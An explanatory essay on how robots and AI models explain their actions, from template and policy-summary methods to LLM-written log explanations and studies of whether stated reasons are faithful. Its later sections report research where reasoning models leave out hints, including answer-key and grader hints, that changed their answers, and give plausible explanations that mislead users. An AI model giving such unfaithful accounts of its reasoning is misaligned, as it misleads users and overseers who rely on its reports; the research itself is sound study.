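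It looks worrying that explanations raised trust in a faulty robot so much. The faultless robot earned only 6.39 when it explained nothing. But the other columns suggest that people were also telling good advice from bad. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper that shares much of the data, puts the robot's errors at 16.7%. If $c$ is the share of correct decisions, $f$ the share of advice followed and $e$ the share of advice that was wrong, then the share of decisions in which people rightly rejected the advice is

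$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c - f + e)$$

For the robot that explained nothing, this gives 7.2% of decisions, so people rejected about 43% of the bad advice and followed about 78% of the good. With the confidence figure, people rejected about 72% of the bad advice and followed 96% of the good. These are rough estimates because restarted missions changed the mix of buildings. The researchers also dropped 18 people for incomplete answers, all of whom had worked with robots that gave explanations, so the remaining people in those groups may have been more patient than average.

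People who heard only a confidence figure also felt they understood the robot's decisions, rating their understanding 5.51 out of 7. But the figure contains no information about how the robot decides, and nobody could learn from it that the camera needs repair.

The figure also depends on how accurately the robot's model describes its sensors. If the camera in the café misses gunmen 60% of the time but the model uses a rate of 30%, the robot will calculate 77% confidence when the correct figure is about 63%, and a template will put the wrong figure into the English explanation.

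### Summaries of when a policy acts

A neural network that turns images into wheel speeds has no labelled probabilities to put into a template. Its behaviour is visible, though, and a program can describe that. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, proposed a way to do this that works for hand-written and learned controllers alike. Applied to the hospital robot, it would go roughly as follows:

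1. Engineers write a list of named conditions that are either true or false in any situation, such as "a person is in the short corridor", "beds are in the short corridor" and "I am carrying medicine".
2. A program records many situations and the action that the robot takes in each.
3. It labels every recorded situation with the conditions that are true in it.
4. It looks for a combination of conditions that holds where the robot takes the long corridor and fails where it does not.
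5. It shortens this combination as far as possible and puts it into a sentence.

Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible situations. Suppose the robot takes the long corridor in six of them. A complete description would list all six, beginning with "a person is in the short corridor, no beds are there and I am carrying medicine". But the robot does the same when it is not carrying medicine, so the program can merge those two situations and leave out the condition about medicine. After a few more mergers, the description becomes "I take the long corridor when a person or beds are in the short corridor."

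To answer the nurse, the robot also says which of these conditions was true this afternoon. If she asks why it didn't take the short corridor, it can compare this afternoon with the situations in which it would have taken that route, and mention the person. This is the contrastive answer she wants, and the program can produce it without examining the network's internals.

The explanation can still use only the words on the engineers' list. If the network has learned to avoid yellow cleaning carts, and the list contains "person" but not "cart", the program will find that "person" separates the two groups of situations quite well, and the nurse will hear the wrong reason. A longer list makes this less likely, but 20 conditions allow more than a million situations, and the robot will have met only a few of them. Real policies also have exceptions. If the robot takes the short corridor past a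 cleaner one time in fifty, the program must either ignore the exception or add clauses until the sentence is too long for a spoken answer.

Hayes and Shah showed that the method runs on several kinds of controller, but this does not establish that it helps listeners understand the robot better. Its explanations also describe when the robot acts but not what the action is for. The nurse can guess from "a person is there" that the robot is trying to avoid a collision, but a visitor who sees a car brake on an empty road could not guess the car's goal.

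### Inferring an intention from behaviour

A program can also estimate a goal from recorded behaviour. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a way to do this for self-driving cars, using "intention-aware policy graphs" that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues introduced in 2025. An observer divides the car's surroundings into a limited number of situations and counts what the car does in each and what happens next. This gives the probability of moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ by action $a$:

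$$P(s', a \mid s) = P(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid s)$ describes the car's choices, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ describes how the world responds.

The observer then proposes desires that the car might have. Each is a desire to take a certain action in a certain kind of situation, such as stopping while a pedestrian is at the crossing. The car's "intention" to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will reach such a situation and take that action, summed over all the paths that lead there. A high value produces an explanation like Montese's, that a car stopped as another vehicle cut in "because it had a high intention to avoid collisions".

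This definition mixes up what the car does to reach a goal with how easy the goal is to reach. Suppose the records show that a car approaching a waiting pedestrian brakes 80% of the time. When it brakes, the pedestrian is still there in 90% of cases, and the car stops for her. When it does not brake, it drives through. Its intention to stop for her is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. At another crossing the car always brakes, but impatient pedestrians have often walked off, and only 72% are still there. The intention is again 0.72, although the car could do no more to stop for them.

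Montese therefore adds a "potential intention", the highest value the car could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. It is 0.90 at the first crossing and 0.72 at the second. The gap at the first crossing shows that something else is affecting the car's choices there. Montese plans to use such gaps to work out priorities, so that a car could explain that it meant to change lanes safely, detected another vehicle, put safety first and stopped.

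This method is close to a numerical version of Dennett's intentional stance. It needs no help from the manufacturer, so a regulator or an insurer could use it to detect bad habits such as ignoring stop signs.

However, the observer can find only the desires she thought of. If a car stops at every crossing because the road markings trigger its brakes, it will still score highly for letting pedestrians cross. Records of empty crossings would expose the mistake, but only if she includes "crossing with nobody there" among her situations. Montese's three-page paper outlines a doctoral project and does not test whether these explanations help anyone. Montese also asks whether reliable explanations are still possible once a language model is part of the agent.

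### Borrowing the words of people who did the same task

People often explain their actions without knowing much about what caused them, and listeners are usually satisfied. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed that machines should do the same. They asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. This produced 225 pairs of an action and a remark. A remark might be "I'm going left because there's a car coming."

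That was too few to train a network, so the researchers wrote rules that generated similar remarks for every situation in the game. They then trained a network of the kind used to translate between languages. It took in a move and the situations before and after it, and produced a sentence in English.

Nothing in that input comes from inside the program that plays the game. Two programs that make the same move in the same place will get the same sentence, even if one is avoiding a car and the other is following a memorised route. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationalisations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", although they should give some insight into what the agent is doing. For the hospital robot, engineers could record porters explaining their detours. If porters tend to say "the floor was wet", the robot will learn to say it too, even if it cannot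 detect water.

On three versions of the game, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences were of the type that the researchers' rules specified for the situation. Always choosing the most common type would have matched the rules 17% to 20% of the time. The test measured how well the network imitated human commentary on the game, so even a perfect score would not have been evidence of the player's reasons.

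The researchers also showed 53 people videos of three robots that behaved identically while fetching food in a dangerous place. One gave rationalisations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. People were more satisfied with the rationalising robot than with the one that announced its moves (p = 0.0059) or the one that displayed numbers (p < 0.001). One participant felt that it was "a friend rather than a robot", while another complained that it talked too much. No robot gave a true reason in equally friendly language, so the study cannot show whether people would prefer an invented reason to a true one, or notice the difference.

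Ehsan and colleagues defend the method by comparing it with people, whose improvised explanations still give others some idea of what they are thinking. The comparison is weaker than it looks. A porter who guesses at his own reasons has eyes like his listener's and similar worries about slipping, but learning programs, as they point out themselves, do not learn to play Frogger as people do. Human commentary is therefore likely to be least accurate for the odd moves that people most want explained. The method is fast and would suit a character in a game, but if a robot that carries medicine used it, the explanations would need a label warning that they may be inaccurate.

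### Language models that read the log

A language model can word an answer without anyone recording porters or writing templates, but it needs information to base the answer on, which for many robots comes from the log. Most of these robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software whose parts constantly publish short messages, such as the current destination or a failure to find a path.

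Scheltinga, in *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, reviews several systems that turn these messages into answers. One by Fernández-Becerra and colleagues uses fixed rules and can answer only two questions. For example, if the distance to the destination has jumped and an obstacle is nearby, it prints "I have changed the planned path because there was an obstacle". A system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues accepts any question. It stores the log in a searchable database, finds the messages closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to a language model with the question. The answer depends on whether the search finds the right messages and whether the model can interpret them.

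Scheltinga tried to improve the reading by training a small model, Mistral 7B, on examples from 75 recordings of a simulated robot. The robot had to visit a series of points, some of them unreachable. For a point inside a known obstacle, a good answer would be "I couldn't get there because my map shows an obstacle at that spot." A second model rewrote each answer for an expert or a non-expert, in one of three lengths.

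The rewritten answers scored better, but the test was rather circular because the language model GPT-4o wrote the example answers, did the rewriting and served as one of the three automated judges. Seventeen roboticists also compared answers, but they saw only the medium-length version for experts, so the study doesn't show how a nurse would find the simpler ones.

Systems that explain a robot's actions from its logs have a more basic limitation when the controller is a neural network. The software around the network might record "obstacle detected" at 2:10 and "entered long corridor" a minute later, but the network doesn't record why the robot turned. A language model that joins the two entries with "because" is inferring a cause from their order. This is often a good guess, but the model would give the same explanation if the robot had turned for some other reason.

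### Estimating what the listener already knows

A robot's answer can be correct but only tell a nurse what she already knows. In *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*, Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues describe a robot that patrols a hospital's geriatric unit and alerts staff if a patient has fallen or a door that should be open is closed. It uses an approach researchers call "model reconciliation". The robot compares its information about itself with its estimate of what the user believes about it, and its explanation should resolve the differences.

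When somebody asks a question, one language model summarises the past five minutes of the log and another identifies the question's topic. The system then looks up the rules developers wrote for that topic. A third model uses the person's past conversations and activity in the staff app to describe how much they are likely to know. The last model writes the answer from all of this. The process takes four to five seconds.

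Gebellí and colleagues replayed two months of real logs and added invented questions. A simulated nurse who had never used the system got a long answer about why the robot had not raised an alarm for a standing patient. One who had asked about a closed door a week earlier got a short answer. One who had been on holiday for over a month got the details again, with a reminder of earlier conversations.

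A follow-up paper replaces the general profile with a list of facts that each user has heard. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues estimate the probability that someone still remembers a fact after time $t$ by a standard forgetting curve:

$$P = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The designers choose $\lambda$ to suit the type of user. If a nurse has a 90% chance of remembering a fact after a week, the formula gives her a 64% chance after 30 days.

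The system has to shorten an answer when the nurse knows the subject and leave it alone when she knows only about other things. To find the relevant facts in her list, it can search for ones that resemble her question, the log or a full draft of the answer. Gebellí and colleagues compared these searches in 140 simulated conversations for each test. The table shows how much shorter the answers became, a week after the first conversation, than answers for someone with an empty list:

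| What the system searched with | User knew the subject | User knew only other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Her question | 35% shorter | 32% shorter |
| The log | 46% shorter | 26% shorter |
| A full draft of the answer | 39% shorter | 3% shorter |

Only searching with the draft answer worked well. The same question, such as why the robot didn't pick up an apple, can have different answers, because the apple may have been out of reach or out of sight. A search based on the question cannot show which answer the user has already heard. After a month, answers on familiar subjects were only 26% shorter, which is the intended effect of the forgetting curve.

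No real users took part, so nobody knows whether the shorter answers were clear. The system also assumes that people learn whatever the robot tells them, and its list contains only facts the robot has explained. The list therefore cannot include a misunderstanding that no conversation has revealed, such as a nurse's mistaken belief that the robot can read "wet floor" signs, even though model reconciliation would be most useful to someone like her.

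### Robots that write out reasons before they act

All these methods add words after the robot has acted, or at least separately from its choice of action. Some newer systems produce words while working out what to do. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) writes short steps in ordinary language before it moves, and Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 (2025) describes what matters in the scene as well as planning a path. A car using Alpamayo-R1 might produce "slow down, because the cyclist ahead is moving into my lane" and then slow down.

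Google's later systems divide the work between models. Infobae's *Gemini Robotics 2 permite el control inteligente de todo el cuerpo* (2026) describes one model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that watches the surroundings, works out the steps of a task, talks with people and tracks progress. It passes the steps to another model that turns images and words into movements. Writing takes time, but Tabletowo's *Mózg nowej generacji. Gemini Robotics ER 2 ma odmienić roboty* reports that ER 2 can work on the next step while the robot carries out the current one. The newest version, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November, keeps the division between planning and movement.

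Google's system is a better starting point for explanations than Waymo's, because the model that talks also plans, whereas the assistant that talks to Waymo's riders has no access to driving data. If Google's model sends the instruction "take the long corridor", those words are part of what caused the robot to go that way. The reason it writes beside the instruction may not have influenced the choice, so that has to be tested separately. The model's words also don't cover how the movement model carries out the instruction. If the nurse asks why the robot swerved sharply around a trolley, the answer may lie entirely in the movement model.

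Developers have mostly measured whether these robots do their jobs. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, gives a 96% success rate for humanoid robots assembling car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories, and a success rate in laboratory tests 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's. These figures are impressive for manual work, but they don't measure how well the robots would answer a factory worker's questions.

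Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026), in *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, looked at the words themselves. They had 24 groups of students discuss how to share out the rooms and rent of a flat, with two robots at the table. After each turn, a language model decided whether a robot should speak, which one, to whom and what it should say. It also wrote an explanation of its decision. The researchers sorted all 610 explanations by theme:

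| What the explanation was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Bringing the group to an agreement | 202 |
| Giving people a fair chance to speak | 167 |
| Aims of the negotiation, such as a fair price | 152 |
| Keeping the conversation going | 59 |
| The state of the conversation | 30 |

Most of these are reasons in Malle's sense, because they name something the robots were supposed to achieve or a fact about the group, such as that somebody had not finished speaking (91 cases). This system had an explanation for everything it did, including the 143 times it kept quiet, whereas the robot in the living-room experiment had no stored reason for driving away.

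In half of the groups, one robot's role was to move people towards agreement and the other's was to challenge them. The explanations fitted the choice of robot well. The model picked the challenger for 58 of the 87 remarks it explained by the aims of the negotiation, but for only 9 of the 94 it explained by agreement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had assigned the roles in advance. A model given those roles can choose the challenger and write a matching explanation, whatever prompted the remark.

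Spitale and colleagues avoid calling these texts "reasoning" because they do not claim to know how the model reached its decisions. They also did not test whether the explanations would make sense to the students.

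## Whether the reason a system gives is the real one

A robot that writes down a reason for everything it does will always have an answer for the nurse, but that answer may have had nothing to do with its choice. An explanation is faithful if it names what did produce the action. For "I took the long corridor because someone was mopping the short one", two things must be true:

- When the robot chose its route, it had information that someone was mopping the short corridor.
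- That information contributed to its choice of the long one.

The information need not have been correct, since a robot also acts on its false beliefs.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds a condition called grounding, which requires that a system's description depend on the thing it describes. Under this condition, if a robot had acted for a different reason, it would have given a different answer. A robot that says "someone was mopping" after every detour fails the condition, even when it happens to be right.

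A faithful explanation need not be plausible, and a plausible one need not be faithful, as some of the robot's possible answers show:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "Someone was mopping", from a robot that avoided the cleaner | "Someone was mopping", from a robot that avoided her yellow cart |
| Implausible | "There was a yellow cart by the wall", from a robot that avoids yellow carts | "I was tired of the short corridor" |

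To lie, a speaker must have the true reason and give a false one to mislead. A language model that words the robot's answers without access to its controller does not have the true reason, so it produces a rationalisation, a plausible reason composed afterwards. The nurse may end up with the same false belief either way, but an engineer can improve a rationalisation by giving the language model better information, which would not stop a lie.

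### Removing the cleaner

Suppose a robot says it took the long corridor because someone was mopping. An engineer can test this answer by rerunning the afternoon in simulation without the cleaner. If the robot still takes the long corridor, that casts doubt on its answer. She can also ask the robot for its reason again after the rerun. If it still says that someone was mopping, its explanation does not depend on what it detected.

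A single rerun can mislead her. Under the scoring used earlier (10 points for a delivery, minus 1 for each minute and minus 20 for a collision), the long corridor is worth 4.8 points. The robot takes it whenever the short corridor is worth less.

| What is in the short corridor | Value of the short corridor | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 2 − 0.2 = 7.8 | Short |
| A cleaner in the middle | 10 − 2 − 4 = 4.0 | Long |
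| A long row of beds | 10 − 6 = 4.0 | Long |
| A cleaner in the middle and a long row of beds | 10 − 6 − 4 = 0 | Long |
| A cleaner at the side | 10 − 2 − 2 = 6.0 | Short |
| A few beds | 10 − 4 = 6.0 | Short |
| A cleaner at the side and a few beds | 10 − 4 − 2 = 4.0 | Long |

Suppose a cleaner was mopping the middle of the corridor, which also held a long row of beds, and either was enough to keep the robot away. If the engineer removed only the cleaner, the robot would still stay away, and she would wrongly conclude that the mopping did not matter. She would make the same mistake about the beds if she removed only those.

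The robot takes a detour when a cleaner is at the side of the short corridor and a few beds are also there, but it would use the corridor if either were removed. "Someone was mopping" therefore passes the test, since removing the cleaner changes the route, but it is only half the reason. A nurse given only that explanation will wrongly expect a detour tomorrow, when the cleaner is at work but the beds are gone.

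A single rerun can also mislead if the robot's policy is partly random. If the robot takes the long corridor one time in five even when the short one is empty, one rerun in five will suggest that the cleaner made no difference. The engineer needs to run the scene perhaps a hundred times with the cleaner and a hundred without, and compare how often the robot takes each route.

She also needs to test the cleaner and the yellow cart separately, with one run that includes only the cart and another that includes only the cleaner. If she deletes both at once, a robot that avoids carts will look like one that avoids people.

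### People who give reasons that were not theirs

People fail tests of this kind as well. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No shopper gave the position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by giving what would normally be a good reason for it, rather than by observing their own thinking.

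Critics, including Newell and Shanks (2014), doubt that the stocking study shows people to be wrong about their own reasons. A shopper who examined the pairs from left to right may have chosen the last one because she found it at least as good as the others. In that case she was correct to deny choosing it for its position.

Experiments on "choice blindness" are harder to dismiss. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one. People detected only about a quarter of these swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. They were not lying, but they sometimes cited a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had, which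 could not have been the real reason for their original choice.

People do better on some other questions. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Morris and colleagues in which people said how much each feature of an option had counted in their choices. Their answers correlated at about 0.80 with the weights revealed by their choices, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of.

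One could argue that a robot's explanations should not have to meet a higher standard than a hospital porter's. Hospitals rely on porters' explanations even though some are surely guesses, and under a stricter rule for machines, nurses would lose answers that are right most of the time. Zerilli similarly argues that people should judge a machine's decisions by the same kind of reasons they accept from officials.

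The argument for holding robots to a higher standard than people is partly that their reasons can be tested. An engineer can rerun the robot's afternoon overnight without the cleaner to see whether it acts differently, which nobody can do with a human porter. The same software may also run in hundreds of hospitals, so one false reason would mislead far more people than one porter's mistake. The nurse also has a lifetime's experience of when people fool themselves, but very little of when robots give wrong reasons.

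The case for the higher standard seems stronger wherever the test takes little effort. How strict to be should also depend on how the answer will be used. A wrong guess about a detour delays the nurse by a few minutes, but one made after a collision could leave the fault unfixed.

### Written reasoning that omits what changed the answer

Researchers can run a version of the removal test thousands of times on language models. They ask a question with and without a hint, and if the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Most of this work is on reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

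*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of openness. These figures come from a summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extended the experiment to 12 models that anyone can download, several of them much newer.

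Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did so in 69.7% of cases overall, from 39.7% for the least forthcoming model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not reliably better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

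| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, compared with Chen and colleagues' 39%, probably in part because his hints were more explicit and his judge more lenient. A different scoring method raised his overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rates depend on such choices, so Young's higher figures don't show that models have become about twice as faithful since 2025. Under every method, the models left out some hints that had changed their answers.

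A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a simpler possibility is that they write short answers and leave most things out. The effect is the same for a user who sees only the answer. A nurse would likewise hear only the robot's last sentence, not the reasoning before it.

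Planted hints are rather artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem in standard test questions with nothing added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. The problem was less common in reasoning models than in other models, but it still occurred.

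### Whether a model can report its own reasons

A model that leaves out a reason might still be able to give it if somebody asked directly. Plunkett and colleagues tested this with preferences that they had put into the models themselves. They trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary decision-makers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat. Each decision-maker compared two options on five features and took the one with the higher total

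$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's score on feature $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature, a random number between −100 and 100. Macbeth might care a great deal about ceiling height and actively dislike natural light. The models saw only choices, never weights.

The researchers then asked the models, in fresh conversations, how heavily they were weighting each feature. The correlations between the reported weights and the weights revealed by the models' choices were 0.54 and 0.50. The original models, without this training, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats cannot explain the result. A correlation of 0.5 is still modest, because the reports account for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights.

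After further training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. For preferences that nobody had trained into the models, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, not far below the best human result. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly.

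Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested grounding more directly by changing a model's internal activity. A network represents a concept, such as dust, as a pattern of activity. He added such patterns to Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, it said yes and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. In 100 trials with nothing added, Anthropic's released models never claimed to notice anything. Self-reports can therefore be grounded, but in this experiment they usually were not. Even when the model named the right concept, it may have made up the rest of its description, such as how the thought "felt".

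In another experiment, similar to the one with the swapped photographs, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had written it. When asked, the model called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended and explained why it had used it. The model was apparently checking its earlier activity, as a truthful explanation would require, but Lindsey had altered that activity.

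The strongest recent case in favour of self-explanations comes from a test of prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues gave a predictor one of a model's answers, for example that a certain patient has heart disease, and asked what the model would answer about a similar patient. The predictor tried with and without the model's explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

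$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the predictor's accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

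The similar cases came from real records and differed from the original in up to two features. Many earlier tests changed one feature at a time, which can miss reasons that matter only in combination, such as the cleaner at the side and the few beds.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved. A reader who saw only the first case would have had no reason to doubt that explanation.

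### Robots and cars that reason in words

Few researchers have run such tests on machines that move, and most of the results are from the past year or so. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in words, calls faithfulness the central challenge. According to the survey, going straight from camera images to a path is easier than writing out reasoning and then following it, so a model in training tends to learn to plan the path without using its own text.

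*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found that driving models' written decisions had little effect on their planning scores. The researchers trained each model to write an analysis and a decision, then plan a path. When they replaced the decision with a contradictory one from another scene, the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A model with no camera images or written reasoning scored 92.92 by relying on text about the car's speed, recent movements and destination. That information is enough for most stretches of road, but it doesn't include hazards such as a child behind a truck.

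In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving models act on the reasons they give. They edited camera images to erase the objects that the models had cited as reasons, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. They dropped scenes where a trace remained, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights, and ran the models again on the rest.

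The new reasoning never cited the erased object, which is encouraging, but the planned path did not always change to match. In one case, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 had given a stopped truck blocking the left side of the lane as its reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, its reasoning called for a nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path was nearly the same as before. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

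They do report how often the models' paths ended on the side that the unedited reasoning had named:

| Model and set of scenes | Scenes where it said left or right | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia's scenes | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia's scenes | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, Nvidia's scenes | 155 | 71 (46%) |

For the two Alpamayo models, the agreement was no better than chance. The measure may understate it, because a car that nudges left around a truck can be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the planned path. But that alone seems unlikely to bring the agreement down to chance.

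AutoVLA's words seem to have little influence on its driving, even though it looks much better in the table. On the DriveLM scenes, Manalu and colleagues replaced its stated decision with one from another scene. Beyond the effect of rewording the text, this moved the path only about 0.5% as far as blanking out the cameras did. Deleting the reasoning moved it 19% as far. So the path depends on some text being there, but hardly on its content. AutoVLA's words and path probably agree because both come from the same images.

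AutoVLA's explanations may still be true despite this. "I am slowing down because of the cyclist" is faithful if the cyclist caused the car to slow down, whether or not the sentence did. Editing the text tests whether the explanation affects how the car drives. Passengers mostly care whether the explanation is true, which researchers can test by erasing the cyclist from the scene and checking whether the car still slows down.

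In some robots, the written reasoning does affect the actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a simulated robot on tasks where it could learn its goal only from the instruction, not from the scene. Corrupting the instruction made the robot fail more often. When the researchers kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the reasoning the robot would have written from the correct one, its success rate recovered by 47.8 percentage points. The reasoning may have mattered more here than in the driving models because this robot had no other source for its goal, whereas a car can usually continue as it was going.

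Even a plan that guides the robot can be a poor account of what it did. *Do What You Say* (2025) points to the gap between a robot's written plan and the physical result. For example, a robot may knock over a cup after writing that it would pick it up.

Training may narrow these gaps. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a machine's performance from reasoning that reflects how it decides. They built a critic, named Pinocchio, that scores whether a driving model's reasoning fits what it observes and whether each step follows from the last. Training with these scores made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations as a leading existing model. But the scores are only a proxy for faithfulness, because reasoning can fit the scene and be coherent without having anything to do with why the car braked.

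### What a fluent wrong reason does to the listener

A false reason would do less harm if listeners could recognise it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question after seeing its answer to a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

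Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. One participant, for example, read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that the model would class police work as dangerous, which it did not. The study is small and GPT-4 is an old model, but it is still a concern that confidence rose a lot while accuracy barely rose. Mayne and colleagues found larger gains, but their predictors were language models, so it is uncertain how much a person would gain from the same explanations.

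*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that when a language model argued afterwards that its answer was correct, users put a lot of trust in wrong answers and became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that this happens because developers train models to produce responses that satisfy people.

Expertise may offer some protection against being misled by fluent wording. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) had 20 people compare fixed-template explanations with ones from a language model, for automated decisions about loans and diabetes risk. Lay people rated the language model's explanations as more factually accurate than the templates, while experts rated them as less accurate. But people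 within each group hardly agreed with one another about accuracy, so this is only weak evidence. If the difference is real, the nurse is in the group that fluent wording misleads.

Explanations do not always increase trust. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people trusted a conventional planning program far more than a language model, and adding explanations to the language model's plans made no significant difference. The researchers think that correctness mattered more. People could presumably see when a plan was bad, but the nurse often cannot when she is waiting at the other end of the building.

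### Whether an approximate reason is good enough

Arnold and colleagues want a robot's explanations to match how it actually works, so they reject reasons composed after the fact. They compare researchers who settle for such approximations to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. They accept that for some shared tasks it matters more that people can predict the robot than that it can explain itself, but they say nobody should relabel that prediction as another kind of explanation.

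The defenders judge an explanation by what a listener can do with it. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Hong and Roth are more cautious and say only that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Both have a point that the standard should not be too strict, because no sentence short enough for a busy ward could describe everything a neural network computed, and every spoken reason, including "someone was mopping", is some kind of approximation.

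Much of the disagreement is about which situations the predictions have to cover. On ordinary afternoons, cleaners and their yellow carts appear together, so "it avoids cleaners" and "it avoids yellow carts" will both pass a test limited to those afternoons, and passing it doesn't justify calling either one the cause. An explanation that also predicts correctly when a cleaner leaves her cart at the door identifies the cause, or something close enough to it for most purposes, and Arnold and colleagues would have little left to object to.

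The robot's wording could show whether it is describing a pattern or claiming a cause. "I usually take the long corridor when someone is in the short one" describes a pattern, which an engineer can check against past journeys. "I took it because someone was mopping" claims a cause for this afternoon's choice. The engineer should let the robot say this only if repeated runs show that removing the cleaner but leaving the cart changes the route. The nurse can plan her next delivery from either sentence, but someone investigating a collision needs the second.
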